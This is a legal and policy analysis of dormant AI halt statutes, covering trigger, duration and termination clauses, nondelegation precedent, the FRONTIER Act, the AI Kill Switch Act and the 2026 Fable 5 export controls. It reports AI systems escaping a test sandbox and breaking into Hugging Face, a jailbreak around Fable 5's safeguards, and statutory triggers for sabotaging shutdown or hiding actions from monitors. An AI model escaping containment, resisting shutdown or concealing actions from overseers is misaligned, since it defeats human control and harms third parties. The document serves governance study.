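# Trigger, duration and termination clauses for a dormant AI halt statute

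## What a dormant halt statute is and what its clauses must do

A dormant halt statute is a law that a legislature passes in advance and that has no effect until someone formally certifies that a stated condition holds. The government can then order companies to stop developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Bills with some of these features were before Congress in 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk".

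Suppose the United States and several other countries agree to stop large training runs (the weeks or months of computation on thousands of chips that produce a new model) if the parties jointly call a halt. Congress does not want a halt today, so it passes a law that bans training runs above a set amount of computation only once a named official certifies that the parties have called a halt. The law may go unused for years, or forever.

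Three clauses contain most of what matters in such a law. The trigger clause sets the condition, names the person or body that certifies it, and sets the evidence standard, or how strong the proof must be. In the example, the condition is a decision by the parties, which an official can confirm by reading a document. A law could instead require a finding that some AI system is dangerous, which is much harder to confirm. The duration clause sets how long the halt lasts and what is required to continue it. The termination clause sets who can end the halt early, what they must show, and what Congress can do if it wants to end the halt but the President wants to continue it.

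### The vocabulary

An activation is one use of the statute, from certification to the end of that halt. It can end by lapse, when its time runs out and nobody renews it, or by rescission, when someone with the power to end it does so early. Renewal is a new decision to continue the halt past its first term. A sunset is the expiry of the statute itself. If the halt in the example lapses after six months, the statute becomes dormant again and an official can use it the next year, whereas after a sunset Congress would have to pass a new statute.

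The default outcome is what happens to a halt if nobody acts. Two statutes with the same trigger and the same six-month term can work in opposite ways if one continues the halt unless Congress votes to end it and the other ends the halt unless Congress votes to continue it. Legislatures often fail to act for reasons unrelated to the merits, so the choice of default probably decides the outcome in more cases than the wording of the trigger does.

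Congress can act on a halt by joint resolution or by concurrent resolution. Both houses pass a joint resolution and send it to the President, and it becomes law if the President signs it or if two-thirds of each house override a veto. A concurrent resolution also passes both houses, but it never goes to the President and does not have the force of law. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to use a concurrent resolution to cancel executive action.

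When an agency certifies or renews a halt, a company that has to stop its training run can usually ask a court to review the decision. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge checks that the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasoned explanation, but does not decide afresh whether the danger is real. The court can therefore uphold a halt even if the agency was wrong about the danger, or overturn one because the agency explained a correct judgment badly.

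### Why write the law before deciding to halt

The usual argument for enacting a halt statute in advance is speed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments tend to adapt to new technology after a disaster. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10 percent. They argue that such a reaction may come too late if AI systems escape human control. Their argument depends on the contested premise that a country might not recover from the first real disaster.

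Before other governments sign a halt agreement, they will want to know that the United States can carry out its part. If Congress still has to debate a bill on the day the parties call a halt, they can rely on the American promise only as far as they expect that bill to pass. A statute enacted in advance removes most of this doubt, though not all of it, because an official still has to certify before the halt takes effect. Legislating early also helps because nobody yet knows which company will be halfway through an expensive training run when the halt comes, so legislators can debate the rules with less attention to who loses.

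Writing the statute early also has drawbacks. A computation threshold that catches only the largest runs today may catch ordinary commercial work, or miss dangerous work, in five years. Officials may also use a power because they have it. Emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", in Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 phrase, which Chief Justice John Roberts quoted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026).

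### The two errors

A halt statute can fail by triggering a halt when there is no real danger, or by not triggering one when there is. Reducing the risk of one error generally increases the risk of the other. For example, a demanding evidence standard protects companies from false alarms but also delays the halt when the alarm is genuine.

A little arithmetic shows how the clauses depend on one another. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence at hand, that the danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of halting for nothing and *M* the cost of failing to halt when the danger is real, and assume that a halt would actually avert the harm. Certifying is then the better bet when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

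*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed danger would do nineteen times as much harm as a needless halt, the official should certify at any probability above 5 percent. If the duration clause cuts the halt's first term in half, and this also halves *F*, the harm from a needless halt, the threshold falls to about 2.6 percent. A legislature can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for starting a halt if it insists on short halts, but should require stronger evidence if it allows long or indefinite ones.

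Nobody has trustworthy values for *F* and *M*, so a drafter cannot use the formula to choose a number. The formula also leaves out what happens at the end of the term. A short halt protects as well as a long one only if it is renewed when the danger persists. Otherwise, the country faces the danger without a halt. The opposite error is a halt that continues after the danger has passed, which even a carefully written trigger cannot prevent. The duration and termination clauses therefore need as much attention as the trigger, which tends to get most of the debate.

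### Laws that wait for a finding

In 1813, the Supreme Court rejected a version of an obvious objection to dormant statutes, which is that only Congress can make federal law and a ban that takes effect on an official's say-so is really the official's law. The Non-Intercourse Act of March 1, 1809 barred imports from British and French ports, with forfeiture as the penalty. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States*, that Act expired on May 1, 1810, and on the same day Congress passed another that tied further restrictions to a presidential proclamation that Britain or France had changed its position. President Madison issued a proclamation on November 2, 1810, and the old ban came back into force on February 2, 1811.

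The owner of a cargo that fell under the revived ban argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its power to the President, but he lost. According to the headnote in the official report of the Supreme Court's decision, *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States*, a legislature may make the revival of an act depend on a future event and have a proclamation announce that event. Lawyers call this contingent legislation. The training-run example follows much the same pattern, in which foreign governments do something, an American official announces it, and a prohibition that Congress has already written takes effect. But the 1810 Act brought back a ban the country had already lived under, whereas a dormant halt statute would impose one that nobody has tried. The headnote also states that a revived act returns in exactly the form it had when it expired, so a technical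 threshold written into a law that may wait a decade could be out of date when the law takes effect.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) stretched the idea. Under the Tariff Act of 1890, the President could suspend the duty-free entry of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. The Court upheld this, reasoning that he was merely finding a fact on which Congress had made the law depend. That description is generous, since whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable is at least partly a matter of opinion.

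The statute in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) allowed the President to adjust tariff rates to equalize production costs at home and abroad. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Congress may delegate such decisions if it lays down an "intelligible principle" for the delegate to follow. This test does not depend on whether the decision is one of fact or opinion. A dormant halt statute can therefore be triggered by an event, such as a decision by treaty parties, or by a judgment about risk. *The Brig Aurora* nearly covers the first kind of trigger, while the second requires the statute to supply an intelligible principle.

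### Nondelegation and major questions today

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its legislative power, and courts still apply it using *Hampton*'s test. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject a nondelegation challenge to the fund through which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes phone companies subsidize service for rural and poor customers. Under Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority, and it must give more guidance when the agency's action would affect the whole national economy than when it settles a narrow technical point. The three dissenters accepted that sliding scale, and a halt on frontier training would fall well toward its demanding end.

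Even there the standard is easy to meet. The Court has accepted phrases as loose as "public interest" and "just and reasonable" when the rest of the statute gave them content. It has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. One of them, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, was a dormant ban on transporting certain petroleum products. The President could activate the ban, but Congress had written no trigger to specify when he should.

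A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax" and says hopes of reviving it have been disappointed again. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the challengers had wanted the Court to drop the intelligible-principle test altogether. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay in the Cato Supreme Court Review, argues in response that none of the precedents would prevent the Court from striking down a delegation in a future case. That is true, but a statute with a defined trigger, a defined prohibition and a time limit would be a poor candidate for such a ruling.

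In the 2025 case, the challengers also objected that the law describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" for the FCC to revise as technology changes. The majority saw no problem, because the criteria for revising it stayed fixed. Congress could probably handle a computation threshold the same way, by stating the threshold's purpose in the statute and letting an agency update the number.

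The decision gives less support to triggers that rely on an outside body. A private nonprofit calculates the fund's projections, and the resulting charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days after publishing it. The majority approved this because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. No American agency would have that control over an international secretariat. A statute that binds companies automatically when a foreign or private body declares a danger is therefore harder to defend than one in which a federal official receives the declaration and decides whether to certify.

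The major questions doctrine concerns how courts read statutes, not what Congress may delegate. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) describes it as requiring Congress to speak clearly if it wants to delegate decisions of vast economic or political significance. *Learning Resources* left the doctrine's reach unsettled. Six Justices agreed that a 1977 emergency law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but, as the law firm Venable (2026) stresses, they split over the reason. Roberts and two colleagues relied on the doctrine and refused to exempt emergency statutes from it. Kagan and two others thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had written in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, dissented along with Justices Clarence Thomas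 and Samuel Alito.

It is therefore uncertain whether the doctrine would apply to a President who stretched a vague law to carry out an international AI agreement. Roberts rejected a foreign-affairs exception for tariffs, a power that the Constitution gives to Congress alone in peacetime, but did not decide the question for other powers. A drafter can avoid the question by stating explicitly that the official may order developers to stop training. Roberts contrasted the emergency law with other tariff statutes, in which Congress had named the power and attached caps, time limits and required findings. On that reasoning, a firm trigger and a fixed term are also evidence that Congress meant to grant the power.

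### Existing federal powers

For the same reason, a government that wanted a halt tomorrow would be on uncertain legal ground. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) reviewed the federal laws that might support a system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, and their short answer on whether these laws suffice was "no". Congress wrote none of them for an AI halt. The Defense Production Act lets the President collect information from industry and prioritize defense contracts. Export controls cover what leaves the country. The 1977 emergency law covers property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, which an American company's training run in an American data center may not involve.

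The closest existing law to an off switch is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which authorizes the seizure or shutdown of electronic "devices" in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues think "devices" might cover computers and servers, but they consider the provision unlikely to be used. An order closing the country's largest data centers based on that one word in a radio-era statute would be close to a textbook case for the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress will have to pass new legislation, and they doubt that ordinary agency rulemaking could keep pace with AI even then.

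## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

In June 2026, the US government forced two frontier models off the market without a halt statute. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. It offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, because it could not separate foreign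 users from American ones in time.

### The June export controls

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a Commerce regulation, lets the department require a particular company to get a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce can do this by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without first making a rule. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told Congress that these letters do not necessarily get the review by other departments that license applications get, S&P Global reported.

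The provisions fit the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere, and that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he feared. It is also doubtful that a person who types a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein still found the legal theory plausible on its face in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The theory is strongest for a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, but these never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model.

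The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. After two weeks of testing, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, but the government's letter gave no specific reasons, so outsiders had little government evidence with which to check the company's account.

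The letter procedure set no end date or test for lifting the controls, so the two sides had to negotiate both. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. On June 26, Lutnick let roughly 100 vetted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. In his letter, as DW described it, Lutnick also relied on the company's promises to look for and fix security risks. He said a license was "no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export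 restrictions*, but he reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Some critics objected to the decision itself. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities, so a government that shuts down a model whenever someone finds a vulnerability will be shutting down models constantly. Others objected mainly to the lack of rules. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process based on technical facts. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who may order such a shutdown, and on what evidence. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

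### What the Secretary would have to find

Trahan had already drafted AI legislation with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced its frontier safety provisions in the US House of Representatives as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

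The definition of that phrase has two layers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
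- the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill then defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition, the harm itself does not have to be near. If a model poses a real chance of a disaster in five years, the risk is arguably present today. Read literally, "imminent" therefore adds almost nothing, and the Secretary could act against any model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a catastrophe. A judge might resist that reading because an emergency power normally implies urgency, but courts usually follow a statute's own definitions. The bill also sets no probability threshold for "material", so one Secretary could accept a 1 percent chance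 and another could insist on 30 percent.

The June dispute shows why the details of the definition matter. Anthropic's main defense was that other AI models could do what Fable 5 had done. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only if they can get it from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model), so the defense would fail under this exclusion. It might still succeed under the first item in the list above, since help that several public models offer is arguably publicly available. A court would have to decide which of these two phrases to give more weight, and that would determine whether the Secretary could act against a model that is no worse than its competitors.

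It is also not quite clear whether an order under the bill could stop a training run in progress. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a company halfway through a run could argue that it has not yet made a frontier model and has nothing to suspend. The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite view, since it includes a company that has only begun training such a model. A drafter who wants orders to cover training runs should say so explicitly. Officials can raise the computing threshold by regulation but cannot lower it, even though better training methods could make smaller runs dangerous.

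### Who decides, and on what evidence

Only the Secretary of Commerce can make the certification. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

For a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that the risk is too urgent. For a final order, which lasts longer, the Secretary must make a written finding that gives its factual basis and the main reasons. This fits the earlier arithmetic about the two errors, in which a shorter halt justifies acting on weaker evidence. But the Secretary needs only the same kind of finding to continue a halt into its second year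 as to issue the first final order.

The bill also calls for a technical assessment of the model before a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". It does not require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary can avoid the assessment by never publishing methods. This makes the safeguard weakest against a Secretary who is most likely to need constraining. A deadline for publishing methods would solve the problem.

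Much of the warning would come from private auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor licensed by Commerce. If the auditor concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill treats safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider benefits, while the Secretary's finding concerns only risk.

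The referral duty has gaps. The Secretary does not have to respond to a referral. Smaller frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, but nobody has to forward those reports to the Secretary, and the bill grants no subpoena power to follow them up. Auditing would also start late. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have up to a year after the first auditor became available to hire one. Section 8 has no delayed start, so for perhaps the first eighteen months the Secretary could halt a model but would receive no mandatory referrals.

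### The timetable

A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the company. The company then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule within 30 days of receiving the application. The order lapses 45 days after service or seven days after the ruling, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order sooner.

Suppose the company applies on day 10 and the Secretary rules on day 40. The seven days after the ruling would run to day 47, but the 45-day cap ends the order first, so the Secretary has only five days to issue a final order. More generally, if the Secretary rules on day *r*, the provisional order ends no later than

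min(45, *r* + 7).

A company that applies on day 1 is entitled to a ruling by day 31, and the order then ends by day 38. Applying early can therefore shorten the provisional order by a week. This helps the company only if the Secretary is not ready to issue a final order, because the Secretary may issue one on the day of the ruling.

If the Secretary never rules on a company's application, the halt ends on day 45, because the Secretary can issue a final order only after ruling on an application or after day 10 has passed with no application. A company that does not apply could face a final order soon after day 10, so any sensible company will apply, if only to hold the Secretary to the deadline.

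The Secretary cannot avoid these limits by issuing successive provisional orders, because a second one against the same or similar activity must rest on "materially different" facts. The Secretary also cannot begin with a final order, which the bill allows only while a provisional order is in effect.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but must make a new written finding on the current facts each time. The longest possible halt with three renewals runs as follows.

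| Stage | What the Secretary must do | Latest end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional order | Make a preliminary determination | Day 45 |
| Final order | Rule on any application and make a written finding | Day 135 |
| First renewal | Make a new written finding | Day 225 |
| Second renewal | Make a new written finding | Day 315 |
| Third renewal | Make a new written finding | Day 405 |

The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. A halt ends unless the official who ordered it renews it, which protects companies from an order that everyone has forgotten. It gives them less protection from an official who wants the halt to continue, because that same official decides on renewal. Presidents have renewed national emergencies for decades under a similar arrangement. A company gets a hearing only on the provisional order, so to challenge a renewal it must apply for rescission or go to court.

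Under the same rules, a clerical error could end a halt that ought to continue. If the Secretary misses a renewal date by a day, the final order lapses. Restarting the halt would require a new provisional order, and the Act bars repeating one unless the facts have materially changed, so an unchanged danger would not qualify. An exception for orders that lapse while the danger continues would be easy to write, but it would need a short deadline so that the Secretary could not use it to avoid the renewal rules.

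### The hearing and the exit test

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, which sounds weaker than the "more likely than not" of an ordinary civil trial. The company can see all the information the Secretary relied on. That access alone would have changed the June dispute, in which Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. But the Secretary also chooses the hearing officer and gives the final ruling, so the company is asking the Secretary to admit a mistake. Still, if the company wins and the Secretary sets the provisional order aside, the Secretary loses the basis for a final order, because no provisional order is in effect.

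Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary must rescind the order if the company meets those criteria, or if lifting it would not create an imminent catastrophic risk. A company can apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

The second ground for rescission matters most when the stated criteria are unreasonable. In June, officials began by demanding a guarantee that no company could give. If a Secretary wrote the same demand into an emergency order, the company could still seek rescission by arguing that the model was no longer dangerous. The first ground could end an order while the danger remains. Suppose the Secretary requires a company to block one hacking technique, the company blocks it, and researchers then discover that a variant still works. The company has met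 the criteria, so the Secretary "shall" rescind, though the Secretary could perhaps issue a new order based on the discovery. It would be better for the first ground to require both that the company has met the criteria and that no imminent risk remains, while keeping the second as an independent ground.

### What the courts could review

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. After that, a company could sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge would apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, and either side could appeal within 30 days of the judgment.

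The main argument for keeping courts out at first is speed. A judge who receives an emergency motion on day 2 will know little about the model and may suspend the order to preserve the status quo, which could be wrong if the danger is real. But if a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, no court ever decides whether the Secretary had enough evidence. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended without any judicial review of the facts. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could close its main product for six weeks on a preliminary determination and then let the order expire.

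Six weeks is a long time for a company that earns billions of dollars from one model. The company could not safely ignore the order in the meantime, because violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day and willful violators could face ten years in prison. One fix would be to let a court review a provisional order after it has ended, but not suspend it while it is in effect. This would keep the initial halt quick and still give the Secretary a reason to be careful.

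### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken on that ground under any other law would be unenforceable unless that law expressly refers to section 8, and the developer could sue to stop it. This clause is the bill's most direct response to the events of June, because section 8's time limits would do little if officials could use an export letter instead.

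The clause probably would not have stopped the June controls. It applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is the ground for an action "in whole or in substantial part". Lutnick's letter cited the danger that an item would reach foreign military intelligence. Another Secretary could cite the same danger and argue that section 8 does not apply, and a court would then have to infer the real motive from a letter containing few reasons. Officials could also keep using other laws against risks below the bill's thresholds, so they might face fewer procedural limits when acting on a small danger than on a catastrophic one.

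The clause also depends on a developer willing to sue, because the bill expressly gives the right to enforce exclusivity only to developers. In June, Anthropic negotiated, and the lawsuit came from a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may often prefer to negotiate too.

Informal pressure would be even harder to bring under the exclusivity clause. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests work because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The clause covers any "action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model, but a court might well decide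 that a request a company accepts is not such an action.

If the FRONTIER Act became law, a later statute that allowed a halt because of imminent catastrophic risk should name section 8, or companies would argue that the halt was unenforceable. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced on the same day, does not name it. A halt triggered by a call from treaty parties rests on a different ground and might fall outside the clause, but adding a cross-reference would be easier than litigating the question. The clause could make a later halt harder to defend in court, but it could not prevent Congress from authorizing one, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

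### One developer at a time

An emergency order must name a developer and the models it covers. It extends to modified versions of those models and to later models trained in substantial part on their outputs or weights. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to evade it. It does not bind a competitor training a similar model on its own. A new model that the developer trains from scratch is covered only if the Secretary adds it.

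This suits a case like Fable 5, where the alleged problem lay in one product, but it suits a general halt badly. To stop five companies for 405 days, the Secretary would need five provisional orders, five final orders and fifteen renewals. Each final order and renewal would need its own written finding, and the Secretary might have to hold five hearings. If one hearing ran late and that company's order lapsed, it could resume training while the other four could not. Those four would then have a strong argument, at least politically, for being allowed to resume too.

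The trigger is also wrong for a halt called by treaty parties, who might act because nobody yet knew how to make the next generation of models safe. The Secretary would have to find that each company's model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk, and an agreement between governments is not evidence of that. Carrying out such an agreement would require a separate clause, like the one in the earlier training-run example.

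Congress would have no formal role in these orders after passing the bill. No vote is required at any stage, and the bill contains no expedited procedure for one. The Secretary must send four congressional committees a copy of each order or renewal within three days, with the reasons, and must report every six months on the use of the power. Congress could still end a halt by joint resolution, but the President, whose own Secretary issued the halt, could veto it.

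### Support, criticism and prospects

In its June 30 post, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It had already accepted that the government should be able to block a release, so at least one company that would be subject to section 8 supports the principle behind it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that Congress needed to get Obernolte's legislation done. The Center for American Progress calls the bill an early attempt at the right problem, but it wants access to the courts and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever law the government uses. Section 8 has no override, and it delays access to the courts by up to 45 days.

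Most of the opposition concerns Section 9, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June would have blocked a broader range of state laws, but only for three years. Section 9 has no end date. Section 8 has no sunset either, so Congress would never have to decide whether the emergency power had worked.

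In September, Obernolte hoped for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico had reported by December 1 that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns section 8. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

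## AI bills whose halt has no end date

A FRONTIER Act order ends unless the Secretary of Commerce renews it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced on the same day in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. That order would stay in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. Two bills from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would impose halts that begin on enactment and continue until Congress acts, in one bill, or a new federal department acts, in the other. These bills are not dormant statutes, because their halts need no certification to start, but a dormant statute could copy their ending clauses.

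### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would first require the Secretary, acting through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules would make each covered company keep the technical means to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. A company is covered if it offers an AI system to others, developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and the company earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the amount of computing power needed to reach the threshold rises unless the Secretary adjusts the figure in the annual update the bill requires.

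The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which must already have happened. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
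- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Without the exclusion, a company that tested its models hard would keep producing grounds for its own shutdown and might test less.

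Only the second kind of incident requires harm. A customer-service model that hides one action from its monitoring software arguably meets the third, so a Secretary determined to act might not have to wait long for a covered incident. The main limit is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The Secretary also could not act on a warning alone. Amazon's discovery in June of a way around Fable 5's safeguards would not have qualified, because finding a weakness is not one of the four kinds of incident.

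The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no evidence standard beyond the word "determines". The Secretary must report the determination and the actions ordered to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. The bill improves on the FRONTIER Act by giving the Secretary subpoena power and the ability to investigate before deciding. It also requires the Secretary to verify compliance, by inspection if necessary.

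Suppose the Secretary issues an order on day 0. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to answer, so the company knows the outcome by day 7. If the Secretary does not answer, the petition fails. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order if it files within 60 days.

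The company gets to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act but is otherwise mostly worse off. A provisional order under that Act lapses if the Secretary never rules on the company's application, whereas under this bill the Secretary can prolong the halt by doing nothing.

After day 60, the bill gives the company no further procedure. It sets no term, renewal process or exit criteria, and it imposes no duty to rescind the order once the danger has passed. A company that fixed the fault in the fourth month could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and might be able to challenge a refusal under general administrative law, but it would have no statutory test to rely on. Proportionality offers limited help because it measures the order against the incident. The company could argue that the incident had become less immediate, but the incident's nature would not have changed. The bill therefore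 combines a trigger that is easy to meet with an unlimited halt, and the arithmetic about needless halts and missed dangers is a reason to avoid that combination. A 90-day term and a duty to state exit criteria, both taken from the FRONTIER Act, would fix most of these problems.

An order also probably could not stop training. The bill lists actions that concern running a model and giving people access to it. An order "may include" those actions, which leaves room for others, but a court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably expect Congress to mention training if it meant training. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks, so the developer has to run it. An order to stop running the model might therefore halt that stage of training but, rather arbitrarily, not the earlier stage, in which the model learns from text.

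### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a lobbying team's summary, says this happened during an internal test. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other public services. OpenAI's incident report and press coverage in August dated the attack to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

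Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cited the break-in when they introduced the bill. But the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped July 13, three days before the disclosure, so the drafters are unlikely to have shaped the trigger around the break-in. The break-in is therefore a fairly good test of the wording. Suppose both bills had already been law, with their rules in place.

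OpenAI's best defense under the Kill Switch Act would have been the testing exclusion. The exclusion covers red-teaming, but the bill defines that as testing "in a controlled environment", and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had left it. The exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A cybersecurity evaluation is structured testing in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was excluded because it took place during one. The Secretary would answer that a break-in at a real company happens outside the test, even if it began inside one. The Secretary's reading seems better, because the exclusion exists to protect simulated failures, but a drafter should not leave this to a court. A sentence ending the exclusion when a system affects anything beyond the test environment would be enough.

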